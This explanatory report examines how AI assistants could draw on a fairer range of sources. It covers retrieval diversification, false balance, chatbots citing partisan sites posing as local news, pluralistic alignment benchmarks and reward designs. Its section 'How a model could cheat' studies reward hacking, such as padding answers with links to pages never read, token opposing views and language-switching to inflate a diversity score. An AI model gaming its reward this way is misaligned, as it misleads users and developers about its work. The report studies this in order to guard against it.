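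*DF-RAG* (Khan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) chooses a level of diversity for each question. The paper reports that its answers score 4 to 10 percent higher than those from plain retrieval on how closely their wording matches the correct answer. The system searches long texts cut into fixed-length pieces, which Brouillette and colleagues say are repetitive from the start. Neither system's results contradict the finding that variety does harm when the search results contain little repetition.

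Better relevance ranking can help more than variety. Brouillette and colleagues first reordered the passages with a slower model that reads the question and each passage together. This raised the share of needed articles found from 75 to 90 percent, by a slightly stricter count. Applying MMR afterwards lowered it to 85 percent.

These results only partly apply to the assistants in the audits. Every article in the main test came from Wikipedia, so the test varied the passages but not the websites, and it can't show what happens when an assistant cites a local paper alongside a national one. The researchers also knew how many pieces of evidence each question needed. An assistant would have to estimate that number, and nobody can say whether the car ban needs evidence on three subjects or eight. The test also left out reworded copies, which are common in news. Finally, the questions had known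 answers, so variety got credit only when it helped find them.

The team also tested a task in which the system gets an argument and has to find the best counter-argument. The closest matches scored 38.3 out of 100, and MMR at 0.5 scored 0.2. This was a single run, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. A good counter-argument covers the same subject in much the same words as the original argument, so a method that avoids similar text discards it. A reranker meant to broaden the sources on the car ban could remove the strongest reply to the argument for the ban.

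### Questions with several good answers

Some questions, such as which towns have closed their centres to cars, have several correct answers, and the evidence may be on pages that have little in common. In *Beyond Single Embeddings*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four retrieval systems on questions of this kind and found that all four did worse when the pages containing the answers were less alike. These systems turn each question into a single point in a space of meanings and look for pages nearby, so they tend to miss some answers when the pages are spread across that space.

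The team trained a system to produce several points for each question and search around each one. It found all the required pages 4 percent more often than the single-point version on one set of questions and 21 percent more often on another. On the questions whose required pages differed most from one another, the improvements were 5 and 144 percent respectively. Sending several queries, as Google's fan-out does, is similar. It widens the search by looking for particular missing things, whereas MMR favours pages unlike those already picked.

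Retrieving varied pages doesn't guarantee a varied answer. *DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) found that, on open-ended questions, standard systems don't fully use the variety in what they retrieve. A source quota applied only at retrieval could therefore leave the written answer much the same. The paper's own system, which repeatedly searches for viewpoints it hasn't yet covered, roughly doubled the diversity of answers without a noticeable loss of quality. This suggests that when a question has many acceptable answers, more variety need not make the response worse.

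Measured accuracy can also miss what people value. In *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification* (2005), Cai-Nicolas Ziegler and colleagues found that spreading a list of book recommendations over more topics made it less accurate. In an online study with more than 2,100 people, it also raised satisfaction, mainly for one common type of recommender. A reader who likes crime novels may well enjoy each of ten suggestions by the same author and still prefer a list that includes some history.

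This supports variety when someone asks an assistant for books, restaurants or ideas for a town square, but it supports variety less strongly in factual answers. People know whether a list of books appeals to them, but they often can't tell whether an answer about a drug is right, so an assistant could make its answers more satisfying but less accurate.

### Open disputes and settled facts

False balance can mislead readers even if every quotation is genuine. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke had students read news articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Students whose article presented both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think experts were divided.

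Telling readers how many experts are on each side may not be enough to prevent this. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler gave all participants a full count of an expert panel's views. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side perceived less agreement among the experts, and distinguished less clearly between issues with and without a strong consensus. An assistant could have the same effect if it reports that a large majority of experts agree and then gives each side a paragraph.

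Both experiments used written articles, not chatbot answers, and neither varied the number of sources. Their results are evidence against giving every position equal space, but not against citing more sources for the same well-supported conclusion.

An assistant therefore needs to identify which parts of a question are open. In an answer about the car ban, it can state plainly that exhaust fumes harm the lungs, but it should set out the main positions on what a quieter centre is worth. Whether shops in a town of this size would lose customers is also a factual question, but the findings from other towns may differ. If they do, the assistant should explain why.

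Factual questions like the one about shops are the hardest. An interested party can make a settled question look open by paying for a few dissenting reports, and a real dispute can look settled if one side publishes far more. Counting the websites on each side would give the wrong answer in both cases. Better signs of a real dispute are that the people who disagree have examined the evidence independently and can name a result that would change their minds.

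Models may not be good at using signs of credibility. According to a 2024 study that Ross and colleagues summarise, when retrieved pages conflicted, models relied mainly on how closely each page matched the query and largely ignored those signs. A page written to match a common question could therefore outweigh a careful review of the evidence.

### Partisan sites posing as local news

Chatbots' answers about elections show the risk of adding sources that are neither independent nor open about who runs them. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots with questions about American elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited a partisan site that looked like a local news outlet. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. In 7.7 percent of answers, a partisan site was the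 only source named in the text.

The rate ranged from 29.2 percent for Grok to 70.8 percent for ChatGPT. With about 24 answers per chatbot, a single answer changes a chatbot's rate by four points, so the order in the middle of the ranking means little. The prompts also appear to have been built around 12 such sites, six on each side, in which case the rate for ordinary election questions is probably lower. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The audit didn't test whether the answers were false or whether they changed anyone's vote.

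Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often in that period, so publishing volume may explain the gap better than any bias in the models.

A separate NPR investigation, described in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), similarly found that ChatGPT cited a network of sites posing as local news in 19 answers about competitive races for the House of Representatives, about half of those tested. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. In an answer about who cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed that candidate first and linked to the site.

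A quota that counts domains would reward an assistant for citing the Beacon, a small, new, apparently local site that most people don't read. Aral and colleagues would limit their quota to reliable sources, but a filter that allows only rated sites would exclude many genuine local papers along with the imitations.

Filtering can work, however. In the original NPR report, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) found that Google's products avoided promoting the sites. Chatbots also did surprisingly well in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which used 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One possible reason is that journalists and fact-checkers write about foreign propaganda, which gives models something reliable to retrieve. A single House race may get little independent coverage,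 so a site that publishes 16 articles about it can easily match a query better than any other source. More local reporting would give models more independent coverage to retrieve, which a quota can't do.

### Source quality and medical accuracy

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found almost no connection between the sources an assistant retrieves and whether its answers to health questions are right. Supporters of quotas and people who would rank by accuracy both assume that sources affect whether an answer is right.

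In September 2026, researchers put 3,611 health questions to Google and compared the AI Overviews with the first five ordinary results. Overviews appeared for 96.4 percent of the questions, and those with citations cited 8.5 sources on average. They included only 44.4 percent of the pages in the ordinary top five. They cited commercial publishers such as WebMD more often than the ordinary results did, and academic and government health services less often. The cited pages also scored lower on four of six standard criteria for health websites, such as whether a qualified author or public institution stands behind the page. These differences in score were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation.

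The team then had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, grade the answers against checklists that physicians had written for each question. The overviews received 54.2 percent of the available points for accuracy and 21.6 percent for completeness. For some questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2 percent of the overviews for those questions contained such a claim.

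The quality of the cited pages had little relationship to an answer's score for accuracy and completeness. The correlation was 0.10 for one set of website criteria and −0.05 for the other, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Answers whose statements matched their cited pages more closely scored no better, with a correlation of 0.01. Overviews without citations scored 40.4 percent, compared with 39.2 percent for those with citations.

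One explanation is that the model writes largely from what it learned in training and then attaches pages that seem to fit. Consistent with this, the team estimates that the cited pages supported only about 57 percent of the cited statements it could check. If this explanation is right, a quota that changed the citations would make the answers little more or less accurate. Readers would get a wider list of links, but the linked pages would have contributed little to the answers.

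The measures are too rough to settle whether more diverse sources make answers less accurate. A page can meet the website criteria, such as having dates, references and named authors, and still be wrong. The software that checked whether pages supported statements agreed with human coders only 81 percent of the time, and such errors can hide a real relationship. The questions were also longer than most searches. On the shorter ones, answers that matched their sources did score slightly better, with a correlation of 0.06. Because the team compared answers to different questions, it couldn't tell how changing the sources would affect a given answer.

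Omissions accounted for 89 percent of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and false statements for 11 percent. Sources that cover different parts of a question could in principle fill such gaps, as they did in the tests that needed two articles. The model would have to read those sources before it writes, and its answer would have to be long enough to include what they add. The average overview has 283 words, and the physicians' checklists had a median of 12 items per question.

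## How a model could be trained for pluralism

Training can change a model's searches as well as its answers. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question several times, a program scores each answer, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward, has to be a number, so training for pluralism requires deciding what to count. Researchers have mostly counted viewpoints or topics in the text, regardless of their source.

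### Three targets

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable model faithfully adopts a requested perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population would.

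Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the three kinds of pluralism with a question similar to the car ban: whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton answer covers broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and keeping the current access. A steerable model told to prioritize people with limited mobility reasons from that priority throughout. For the distributional target, they imagine a population split 50, 30 and 20 percent among the three positions, and the model's answers should match those shares.

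The distributional target suits a researcher who wants to simulate an opinion poll, but it suits a resident badly. A model could meet it by telling half the city's residents to expand the car-free streets and a fifth to leave them alone, without mentioning the other positions to anyone. Sorensen and colleagues also ask whose opinions a general product like ChatGPT should match. Even a perfect match for the whole population can hide large errors about groups within it. In an example by Wu and Bodhwani, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large group favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points but exactly right about the population.

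For contested questions, the Overton target is the most natural default, with steering available on request. The difficulty is deciding which answers are "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it, so a popular falsehood can qualify under the second criterion. They allow developers to impose further limits, and they warn that a badly drawn window leads to false balance. To address this, they suggest stating how much support each answer has. Koehler's experiment suggests that this would only partly work, because quoting one expert from each side weakened the effect of showing people a full count of expert opinion.

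Steering has its own risks. A model told to answer as a disabled resident may produce a stereotype, and somebody has to decide which perspectives the model should refuse to adopt.

None of the three targets requires diverse sources. The council's page on its public consultation could supply every position for an Overton answer. A steerable model can argue on behalf of disabled residents using what it learned in training, and a distributional model can match a survey's results without citing anything. An answer that links to ten newspapers can still miss all three.

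### Measuring the range of viewpoints

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the Overton target. Its 1,208 participants were recruited to match the American population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each wrote down their own view on three of 60 contested questions, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented it. Participants also voted on each other's statements, and the researchers used these votes to group people by viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4.

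The score is the share of viewpoints that an answer covers. On gun control, for example, the team found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only stricter laws, which 61 percent of participants favoured, and a mixed position held by 5 percent would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters and would give the same answer 0.66. The choice between the two versions resembles Helberger's choice between deliberative and participatory models, since the first version treats all views equally and the second gives popular ones more weight.

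The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, so a typical answer satisfied the holders of about two in five viewpoints. Taking the best of the eight answers for each viewpoint would have raised the score to 0.69. On the weighted version, seven of the eight models did worse than an imaginary model that satisfied only the largest group on each question. The threshold for counting someone as satisfied may be part of the reason. Someone who strongly supports stricter gun laws might give a balanced answer a 3, even if it states their case correctly, because it also states the opposite case.

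People in another study tended to see the models that covered more viewpoints as more politically slanted. Only seven models appeared in both studies and the correlation was moderate (−0.41), so this could easily be chance. If it isn't, a plausible reason is that a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most of the positions people hold.

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Newer benchmarks also rely less on surveys. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which breaks real online discussions into single opinions, groups similar ones and has a language model check which groups an answer expresses. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also automated their own test, by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro what a person had written and their ratings of other answers, and having it predict how well represented that person would feel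 by a new answer. Its scores ranked the models in nearly the same order as people's scores did (a rank correlation of 0.88). Automatic scores make training possible, because reinforcement learning needs far more ratings than a survey can supply.

Other benchmarks have similar names but measure something different. *POW* (2025) pushes 28 models towards the most extreme political positions they are willing to state, which is closer to a test of steering. *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) asked 20 models the same open question ten times and counted the meaningfully different answers. GPT-4o gave 2.9 on average. Meta's smallest Llama model gave 6.7 and its largest 3.2, so more capable models don't necessarily give more varied answers. The researchers switched off web search where they could, so these figures are weak evidence of how varied an assistant's answers would be if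 it read different pages on each run.

Getting more variety may not require retraining a model. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 open-weight models on questions with many good answers and found that different models did best on different questions. Its measure weights each distinct answer by quality. The best single model scored 23.8 percent, while picking the best model for each question would have scored 33.0 percent. A small program trained to guess the best model for each question scored 26.3 percent. An assistant could use a similar program to choose among models, though the study's questions included many requests for stories and ideas and few disputes like the one about cars.

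### Changing the search and the answer

A developer can change how the model writes queries, how the system reranks pages, how the model writes the answer, or what the reward favors. Reranking alone looks like the weakest choice. On factual questions it helped mainly when the search results were repetitive, and on open questions it hardly changes what the model writes.

DIVERGE, the system by Hu and colleagues, combines the first three. It needs no training and works through instructions to an existing model:

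1. The model searches, answers the question in the usual way and summarises the viewpoint it took.
2. It looks at the viewpoints covered so far and names one that is missing.
3. It writes a search query for that viewpoint and searches the open web.
4. A reranker favours pages that match the query, and penalises those that resemble pages from earlier rounds or pages it has already picked in this one.
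5. The model writes an answer from the new viewpoint and the new pages, then revises it so that it still addresses the original question.
6. The system stores the viewpoint and the pages, and returns to the second step.

The first answer to the car question might cover shop takings and air quality but not disabled residents. In the next round, the model could detect that gap and search for "car-free centre disabled access". That query would find the page on getting to the doctor, which the original queries missed.

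Hu and colleagues tested DIVERGE with four models on 200 open-ended questions, half of them about political and social issues, and collected ten answers to each. They split the answers into single claims, measured what share were distinct, and combined this with a quality rating by a language model. The table shows GPT-5 mini's combined score (maximum 1) on the political and social questions.

| Method | Combined score |
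|---|---|
| No search | 0.35 |
| Ordinary search | 0.22 |
| Ordinary search with a diversifying reranker | 0.28 |
| DIVERGE | 0.72 |

Searching the web made the answers less varied, and diversifying the pages restored only part of that variety. Quality ratings for DIVERGE's answers averaged less than 2 percent below those for the same models' direct answers. Among 30 of its weaker answers, 40 percent had partly drifted from what the user wanted, 30 percent gave overly generic advice, and 17 percent dwelt on side issues. Hu and colleagues warn that the method could expose people to less accurate information on medical or financial questions, and that it may still underrepresent minority views.

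The test rewards variety across ten answers, but a resident usually reads only one. An assistant would have to merge the ten into one readable answer, which could drop some of the viewpoints again.

In *Plan-and-Refine*, Salemi, Samarinas and Zamani (2025) start from a single answer and do train the model. Their system first writes four different plans for answering the question, each listing the aspects to cover, why each aspect matters and a search query for it. The system retrieves the same number of pages for every aspect so that none crowds out the others. It then writes an answer from each plan, edits the answers several times, and uses a separate scoring model to choose the most factual and complete version.

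To train the system, the team had it write 32 plans for each practice question and an answer from each plan. A program scored the answers for factual accuracy and coverage of subtopics. The team kept only the plans behind the top 5 percent of answers and trained the planner to write plans like those. They trained the editor on pairs of answers with clearly different scores, teaching it to turn the worse answer into the better one.

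They used Gemma 2, a small Google model, and tested it on 200 questions of the kind people post on question-and-answer sites. The comparison below is with the same model using ordinary search, trained on the same kind of score but without plans.

| | Subtopic coverage | Factual accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, trained | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Plan-and-Refine | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

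Coverage rose without a loss of accuracy. The system had learned from the same kind of score that the team reported, which favors the system in that comparison. But two people who compared answers to 50 questions also preferred the Plan-and-Refine answer 63 percent of the time and the other answer 29 percent of the time. Most of the gain came from planning and from choosing among many drafts. In a test with a single plan and no editing, training the planner raised the combined score from 0.56 to 0.58.

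On a second set of questions, one version, an untrained planner with a single plan, raised coverage from 0.51 to 0.67 but lowered factual accuracy from 0.67 to 0.63. Writing more plans mainly helped coverage, and more rounds of editing mainly helped accuracy. A developer who uses the plans without the editing may therefore get broader answers with more mistakes.

The reward can also target viewpoints directly. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to list several perspectives on a situation and then summarise them. The reward rises with the share of reference perspectives the list covers and the share of its items that differ from one another. On an automatic test of coverage, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 16.6 before training, 27.2 when told to give many perspectives, and 46.7 after training.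 A language model wrote the reference perspectives and people reviewed them later, so the trained model may have learned to cover the perspectives another model would generate. The trained model also never searched the web, so its range of viewpoints widened without the use of sources.

### Why user votes may not help

Companies already train models on people's preferences, usually by showing someone two answers and asking which is better. This training would gradually teach models to balance their sources if users liked balanced sourcing, but the votes Yang studied didn't depend on the slant or quality of the cited outlets. In those 1,534 comparisons, longer answers won more often. Training on such votes would therefore teach a model to write longer answers, regardless of which outlets it cited.

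The result is weaker evidence about political questions. Most people in the data asked about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment, where an outlet's slant hardly matters. The answers also cited right-leaning outlets so rarely that voters had little chance to show whether they wanted them. The annotators who compared Plan-and-Refine with ordinary search judged that Plan-and-Refine covered more topics in 64 percent of cases, so people can notice breadth in the text when asked to look for it, but they may not look at the links.

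Ordinary preference training can also reduce variety. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on a reward for quality alone. The number of different answers it gave in ten tries on NoveltyBench fell from 5.3 to 2.1. The training pushes the model towards whichever answer scores highest on average, even if several others are nearly as good.

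### Rewarding quality and diversity together

The method that Li and colleagues propose, DARLING, multiplies the two:

Reward = quality × diversity

The model writes eight answers to the same request. A second model, trained on human judgements, decides which of them mean the same thing, and an answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it. For example, if two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug", each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. The remaining jokes differ from all the others and get 1. The model receives the highest reward for a joke that is both good and different from all the others.

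| Llama 3.1 8B | Different answers in ten tries | Wins against a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3 | 31.9% |
| Trained on quality | 2.1 | 48.7% |
| Trained on quality × diversity | 5.5 | 55.2% |

DARLING kept the variety and also improved quality, as judged by GPT-4o. It did the same for a 70-billion-parameter model. On competition mathematics, two other models trained with DARLING found the right answer on the first try 1.9 and 3.5 percentage points more often than when trained with a reward for correctness alone. Li and colleagues think that rewarding unusual attempts makes the model explore more during training and so discover better solutions. But on one set of hard requests, the 8-billion-parameter model won 31.1 percent of comparisons when trained with DARLING and 33.9 percent when trained for quality alone, a difference that may be due to chance.

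The mathematics results are weaker evidence about news than they seem. A mathematics solution is either right or wrong, so its quality score is 1 or 0, and a wrong solution gets no reward however original it is. Most answers about a car ban would be partly right, so the way the reward combines quality and originality would matter a great deal.

One possible answer to the resident, P, has an accuracy of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.4. Another, Q, has an accuracy of 0.8 and a diversity of 1.0. A developer could score them by adding diversity to accuracy with some weight w, multiplying accuracy by diversity, or counting diversity only for answers above a minimum accuracy, here 0.85.

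| Rule | P | Q | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy + 0.1 × diversity | 0.94 | 0.90 | P |
| Accuracy + 0.3 × diversity | 1.02 | 1.10 | Q |
| Accuracy × diversity | 0.36 | 0.80 | Q |
| Accuracy + 0.3 × diversity, if accuracy is at least 0.85 | 1.02 | 0.80 | P |

When the developer adds the scores, Q wins once w exceeds about 0.17, because Q's lead of 0.6 in diversity then outweighs its deficit of 0.1 in accuracy. The weight sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a point of diversity. Multiplication has no weight to set, which is partly why Li and colleagues chose it, but it also trades accuracy for diversity, only less visibly. Under multiplication, Q would still tie with P if Q's accuracy fell to 0.36. That loss of accuracy might be tolerable when someone wants ideas for a town square, but it would be reckless when someone asks about the dose of a painkiller.

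The minimum-accuracy rule protects against this, but it makes the score jump at the threshold. At an accuracy of 0.84, Q gets no credit for its range, while at 0.86 it beats P for any weight above about 0.07. The rule also needs an accuracy score precise enough to tell 0.84 from 0.86, and nobody has one for contested questions. A sensible developer would probably set a high minimum for medicine and elections and use a looser rule for questions of taste. In their experiments, Li and colleagues found only small differences between adding and multiplying.

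DARLING compares separate answers to one request, so it doesn't reward an answer for containing several views. If half the answers on the car ban argued for it and half against, each would earn a reasonable diversity score, but every resident would still get a one-sided answer. A developer who wants to meet the Overton target has to measure diversity within each answer, as Fu and colleagues do.

The four methods differ in what they treat as diversity:

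| Method | What it changes | What counts as diverse |
|---|---|---|
| DIVERGE | Queries, reranking and writing | Different claims across ten answers |
| Plan-and-Refine | Queries, writing and the choice of draft | Subtopics covered in one answer |
| Fu and colleagues | The reward | Perspectives covered in one answer |
| DARLING | The reward | Different meanings across answers to one request |

All four scores measure only the text, so they would not change if every page came from one newspaper. DIVERGE's reranker penalises similar pages, but it also compares only their wording, so it would not penalise five dissimilar articles from the same site.

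A developer could adapt these methods to sources. For one answer, the reward could include the effective number of independent publishers behind it. Concentration across all users is harder to train on because it can only be measured over many answers. One option is to adapt DARLING's comparison within a group by comparing the sources of a large batch of answers to different questions, and giving an answer more credit if few of the others relied on the same publishers. That would push a model away from Reuters or Reddit whenever another page served equally well. Without a strict accuracy rule, it would also push the model away from the best medical page because many people need it.

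### How a model could cheat

Training reinforces whatever raises a model's reward, whether or not the developer intended it. Li and colleagues saw this when they replaced their meaning-based measure of diversity with a count of unusual word sequences. On mathematics problems, the model often switched to another language or added remarks about how hard the problem was. Its diversity reward rose, but it solved slightly fewer problems on the first try than a model trained without one.

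A reward for citing many publishers would encourage the model to pad its answers with links to pages it never read. The scoring program should credit a link only if the search log shows that the model opened the page and the page supports the sentence beside it. A page that passes both checks may still have added nothing to the answer. To test this, the developer can remove the page, have the model answer again several times, and see whether the content changes more than it does between repeated answers with the page included. This takes many extra model runs, so it would have to be done on a sample. The support check also makes mistakes, as it did in the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, and a model could learn to exploit them.

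Rewarding a model for including different viewpoints can encourage token opposition, such as a final sentence saying that some residents disagree. A program that checks only whether the opposing view appears won't catch this. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' approach is better because people who hold a view judge whether the answer represents it. A motorist who opposes the ban would be unlikely to give that sentence a 4 out of 5. People can't rate every training answer, so a program would have to imitate their ratings and be checked regularly against new human ones.

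One vague sentence can also earn credit for several views at once. "People worry about the effects on daily life" sounds a little like the objections of the shopkeepers, the disabled residents and the night-shift workers. Fu and colleagues prevent this by pairing each perspective in the answer with at most one reference perspective. They also lower the reward for repetition, because a model might otherwise state one argument five times in different words. The penalty wouldn't be enough without the coverage score, because an answer with a single perspective contains no repetition.

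Copies published under different names are the hardest to detect. The scoring program can compare the articles' text and count near-copies once, and it can group sites by owner. Detecting rewritten copies requires checking whether the articles rely on the same interviews, documents or figures. Ownership records won't help with a site like the Kalamazoo Beacon, which posed as local news, if its backers stay hidden. A cautious developer might give no diversity credit to sites whose owners are unknown, though this would also deny credit to some genuine local blogs.

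A model could also learn to invent disagreement. If every extra viewpoint raises the reward, the model will add a second side even when asked whether exhaust fumes harm the lungs. Wu and Bodhwani say that an Overton score needs evidence that the perspectives are valid, as well as a count of how many appear. The training set should therefore include many settled questions on which an unsupported second view lowers the reward.

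### What developers' rules ask for

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of the early 2025 version, which include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". These match the Overton and steerable targets fairly closely. Both are user-level rules, which are defaults that a user can change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a "Chain of Command" determines which instruction applies when OpenAI, a developer and a user give conflicting ones. A resident could therefore ask for only the case against the ban and get it.

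Under the objectivity rule in that version, models were to describe significant views fairly, especially those that reliable sources support, but the rule set no target for the number or spread of sources. OpenAI also commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. That commitment is compatible with promoting source diversity to improve answers, but it seems to leave little room for a quota meant to keep local newspapers in business.

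The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, takes a similar approach. By default, Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, use neutral words and keep its opinions on heated political issues to itself. It should also be willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold. The constitution rules out false balance where the evidence is clear. It too sets no target for the range of publishers an answer draws on.

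Both companies have tested whether their models follow such rules. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, phrased with different political slants. It scored five kinds of bias, including covering one side of an issue more fully than the other. OpenAI left out web search because, it said, separate systems retrieve and select the sources. A month later, Anthropic published a test that gives a model paired requests from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A grader checks whether the model helps equally well with both, acknowledges opposing views and avoids refusing.

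A model could score well on both tests while taking all its news from Reuters and the Associated Press. Either company could extend its test to sources with fairly little work by turning on web search, sending the same paired requests, and recording which publishers the model reads and cites for each side.

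## Who decides what counts as a fair range of sources

A company that records which publishers its model cites still has to decide what the mix should be. It has to choose categories, such as left and right, local and national, large and small, or public and private, and decide what share each category ought to have. Neither choice is neutral. An answer that cites twelve national newspapers, split evenly between left and right, could pass a test of political balance but fail one that requires local sources.

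### One question, four reference points

Suppose an answer about the car ban has room for twelve sources, and each source favours banning private cars, charging drivers or making no change. In this imaginary city, outlets that favour no change have half the news audience, while those that favour a ban and those that favour charging have a quarter each. Of the researchers who study such schemes, two thirds favour charging, a quarter a ban and a twelfth no change. Of the residents, half favour a ban, a sixth charging and a third no change.

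| Shares based on | Ban private cars | Charge drivers | Leave streets open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| News audience | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Expert opinion | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Public opinion | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The kinds of source would differ too. The audience list would rely heavily on the popular daily paper and the regional broadcaster, and the expert list would rely heavily on traffic studies. The public list might include several residents' groups, while the equal list would give the motorists' club as much space as the cycling campaign.

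Equal shares depend on how someone divides up the positions. If the developer splits "charge drivers" into charging everyone and charging only lorries, there are four positions with three sources each, and sources that support charging make up half the list instead of a third.

Judging citations against audience shares requires less judgement, but it favours outlets that are already popular. By this standard, a new local website with no readers would deserve no citations. A large share for the BBC in answers about British news would be fair, and its absence from ChatGPT's answers would be the problem to correct.

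Weighting views by how many experts hold them suits factual questions, such as what happens to shop takings, but somebody still has to choose the experts. Traffic engineers, retail economists and disability access specialists may each have a different majority view. Their expertise also can't settle value judgments, such as whether a quieter centre is worth a longer trip to the doctor.

Choosing sources in proportion to public opinion suits that kind of question better, but it can leave out small groups. If one resident in fifty uses a wheelchair, a proportional list of twelve sources would include no wheelchair users. The result also depends on whether people who drive in from the suburbs count as part of the public.

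A sensible answer would therefore follow expert opinion on the factual parts of the question and, on the rest, give each view either equal space or space in proportion to its public support. Applying a single target to all of the assistant's answers would rule this out.

### Private raters

Auditors mostly rely on private raters, such as Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard, to sort thousands of websites into the categories. NewsGuard scores websites out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and discloses its owner.

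A questionable rating does limited harm in an audit, because other researchers can repeat the analysis with different ratings. It matters far more if a developer builds the rating into a filter or a training reward. If an assistant cited only sites with at least 60 points, a rater who lowered a local paper's score from 61 to 59 would remove it from all of that assistant's answers. The objection to relying on raters is that it gives them an editor's power over papers they don't run and readers they aren't accountable to.

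Raters can also be wrong about a site or not have rated it. Media Bias/Fact Check's political scale is largely American, so it fits poorly in countries where conservative parties support public health insurance. A developer who treated unrated websites as unreliable would exclude most small sites.

Raters also face political pressure. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, soon to chair the US communications regulator, wrote to Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple to question their dealings with NewsGuard.

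A developer can limit a rater's power by acting only where several independent raters agree, and by letting websites appeal. It could also avoid most of the objection by using ratings only to check the assistant's sourcing afterwards, because no single score would decide whether a site appears.

### What German regulators have decided

Several public authorities also claim a say, but none has defined a fair range of sources. Germany's fourteen state media authorities, which supervise private broadcasting and online media, have gone furthest. They make joint decisions through a commission called ZAK.

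The authorities commissioned two reports. The first, Lewandowski's *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen und ihre Auswirkungen auf die Meinungsvielfalt* (2025), concluded that AI answers can widen the range of positions people see because they combine several sources in an easily digestible form. Lewandowski expects the harm to come later. If publishers can no longer pay for their work, more of the available material will come from organisations that don't need to earn money from it, such as political parties, PR agencies, campaign groups and companies. An assistant could then cite as many websites as before, but more of them would have a stake in the answer.

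In mid-January 2026, two of the authorities opened proceedings against Google and Perplexity, according to heise online's *AI Overviews*. The second report, Oster and Busch's legal opinion *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* (2026), followed in June. On 14 July, ZAK decided that German media law applies to both services. Both companies had a month to appeal. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the Google decision as in force in *Commission on Licensing and Supervision issued decision finding German media law applicable* (2026).

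The law is the State Media Treaty, an agreement among the German states. It has special rules for media intermediaries, services that select and present other people's journalism without combining it into a package of their own. Most of these rules apply only to services with at least a million monthly users in Germany. An intermediary has to publish the main criteria it uses to select and present content, each one's weight, and how its algorithms work.

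An intermediary also may not discriminate against journalism whose visibility it strongly influences. Oster and Busch explain that only two practices count as discrimination. The first is systematically departing from its published criteria, without good reason, to help or harm a particular outlet. The second is using criteria that systematically hinder particular outlets, for example by deliberately showing some newspapers less often because of their politics. The affected publisher can complain, and regulators can act on their own initiative in obvious cases.

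These rules set no target for diversity. An assistant that openly and consistently favoured fast, well-linked websites could cite the same few newspapers every day without breaking them. A small newspaper that objected would have to show that the criteria systematically hinder it.

According to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*, ZAK found that Google discriminates by placing its own summaries above the links to journalism. The finding wasn't about which newspapers AI Overviews cite. The regulators found only that Perplexity lacked a representative in Germany and some required disclosures.

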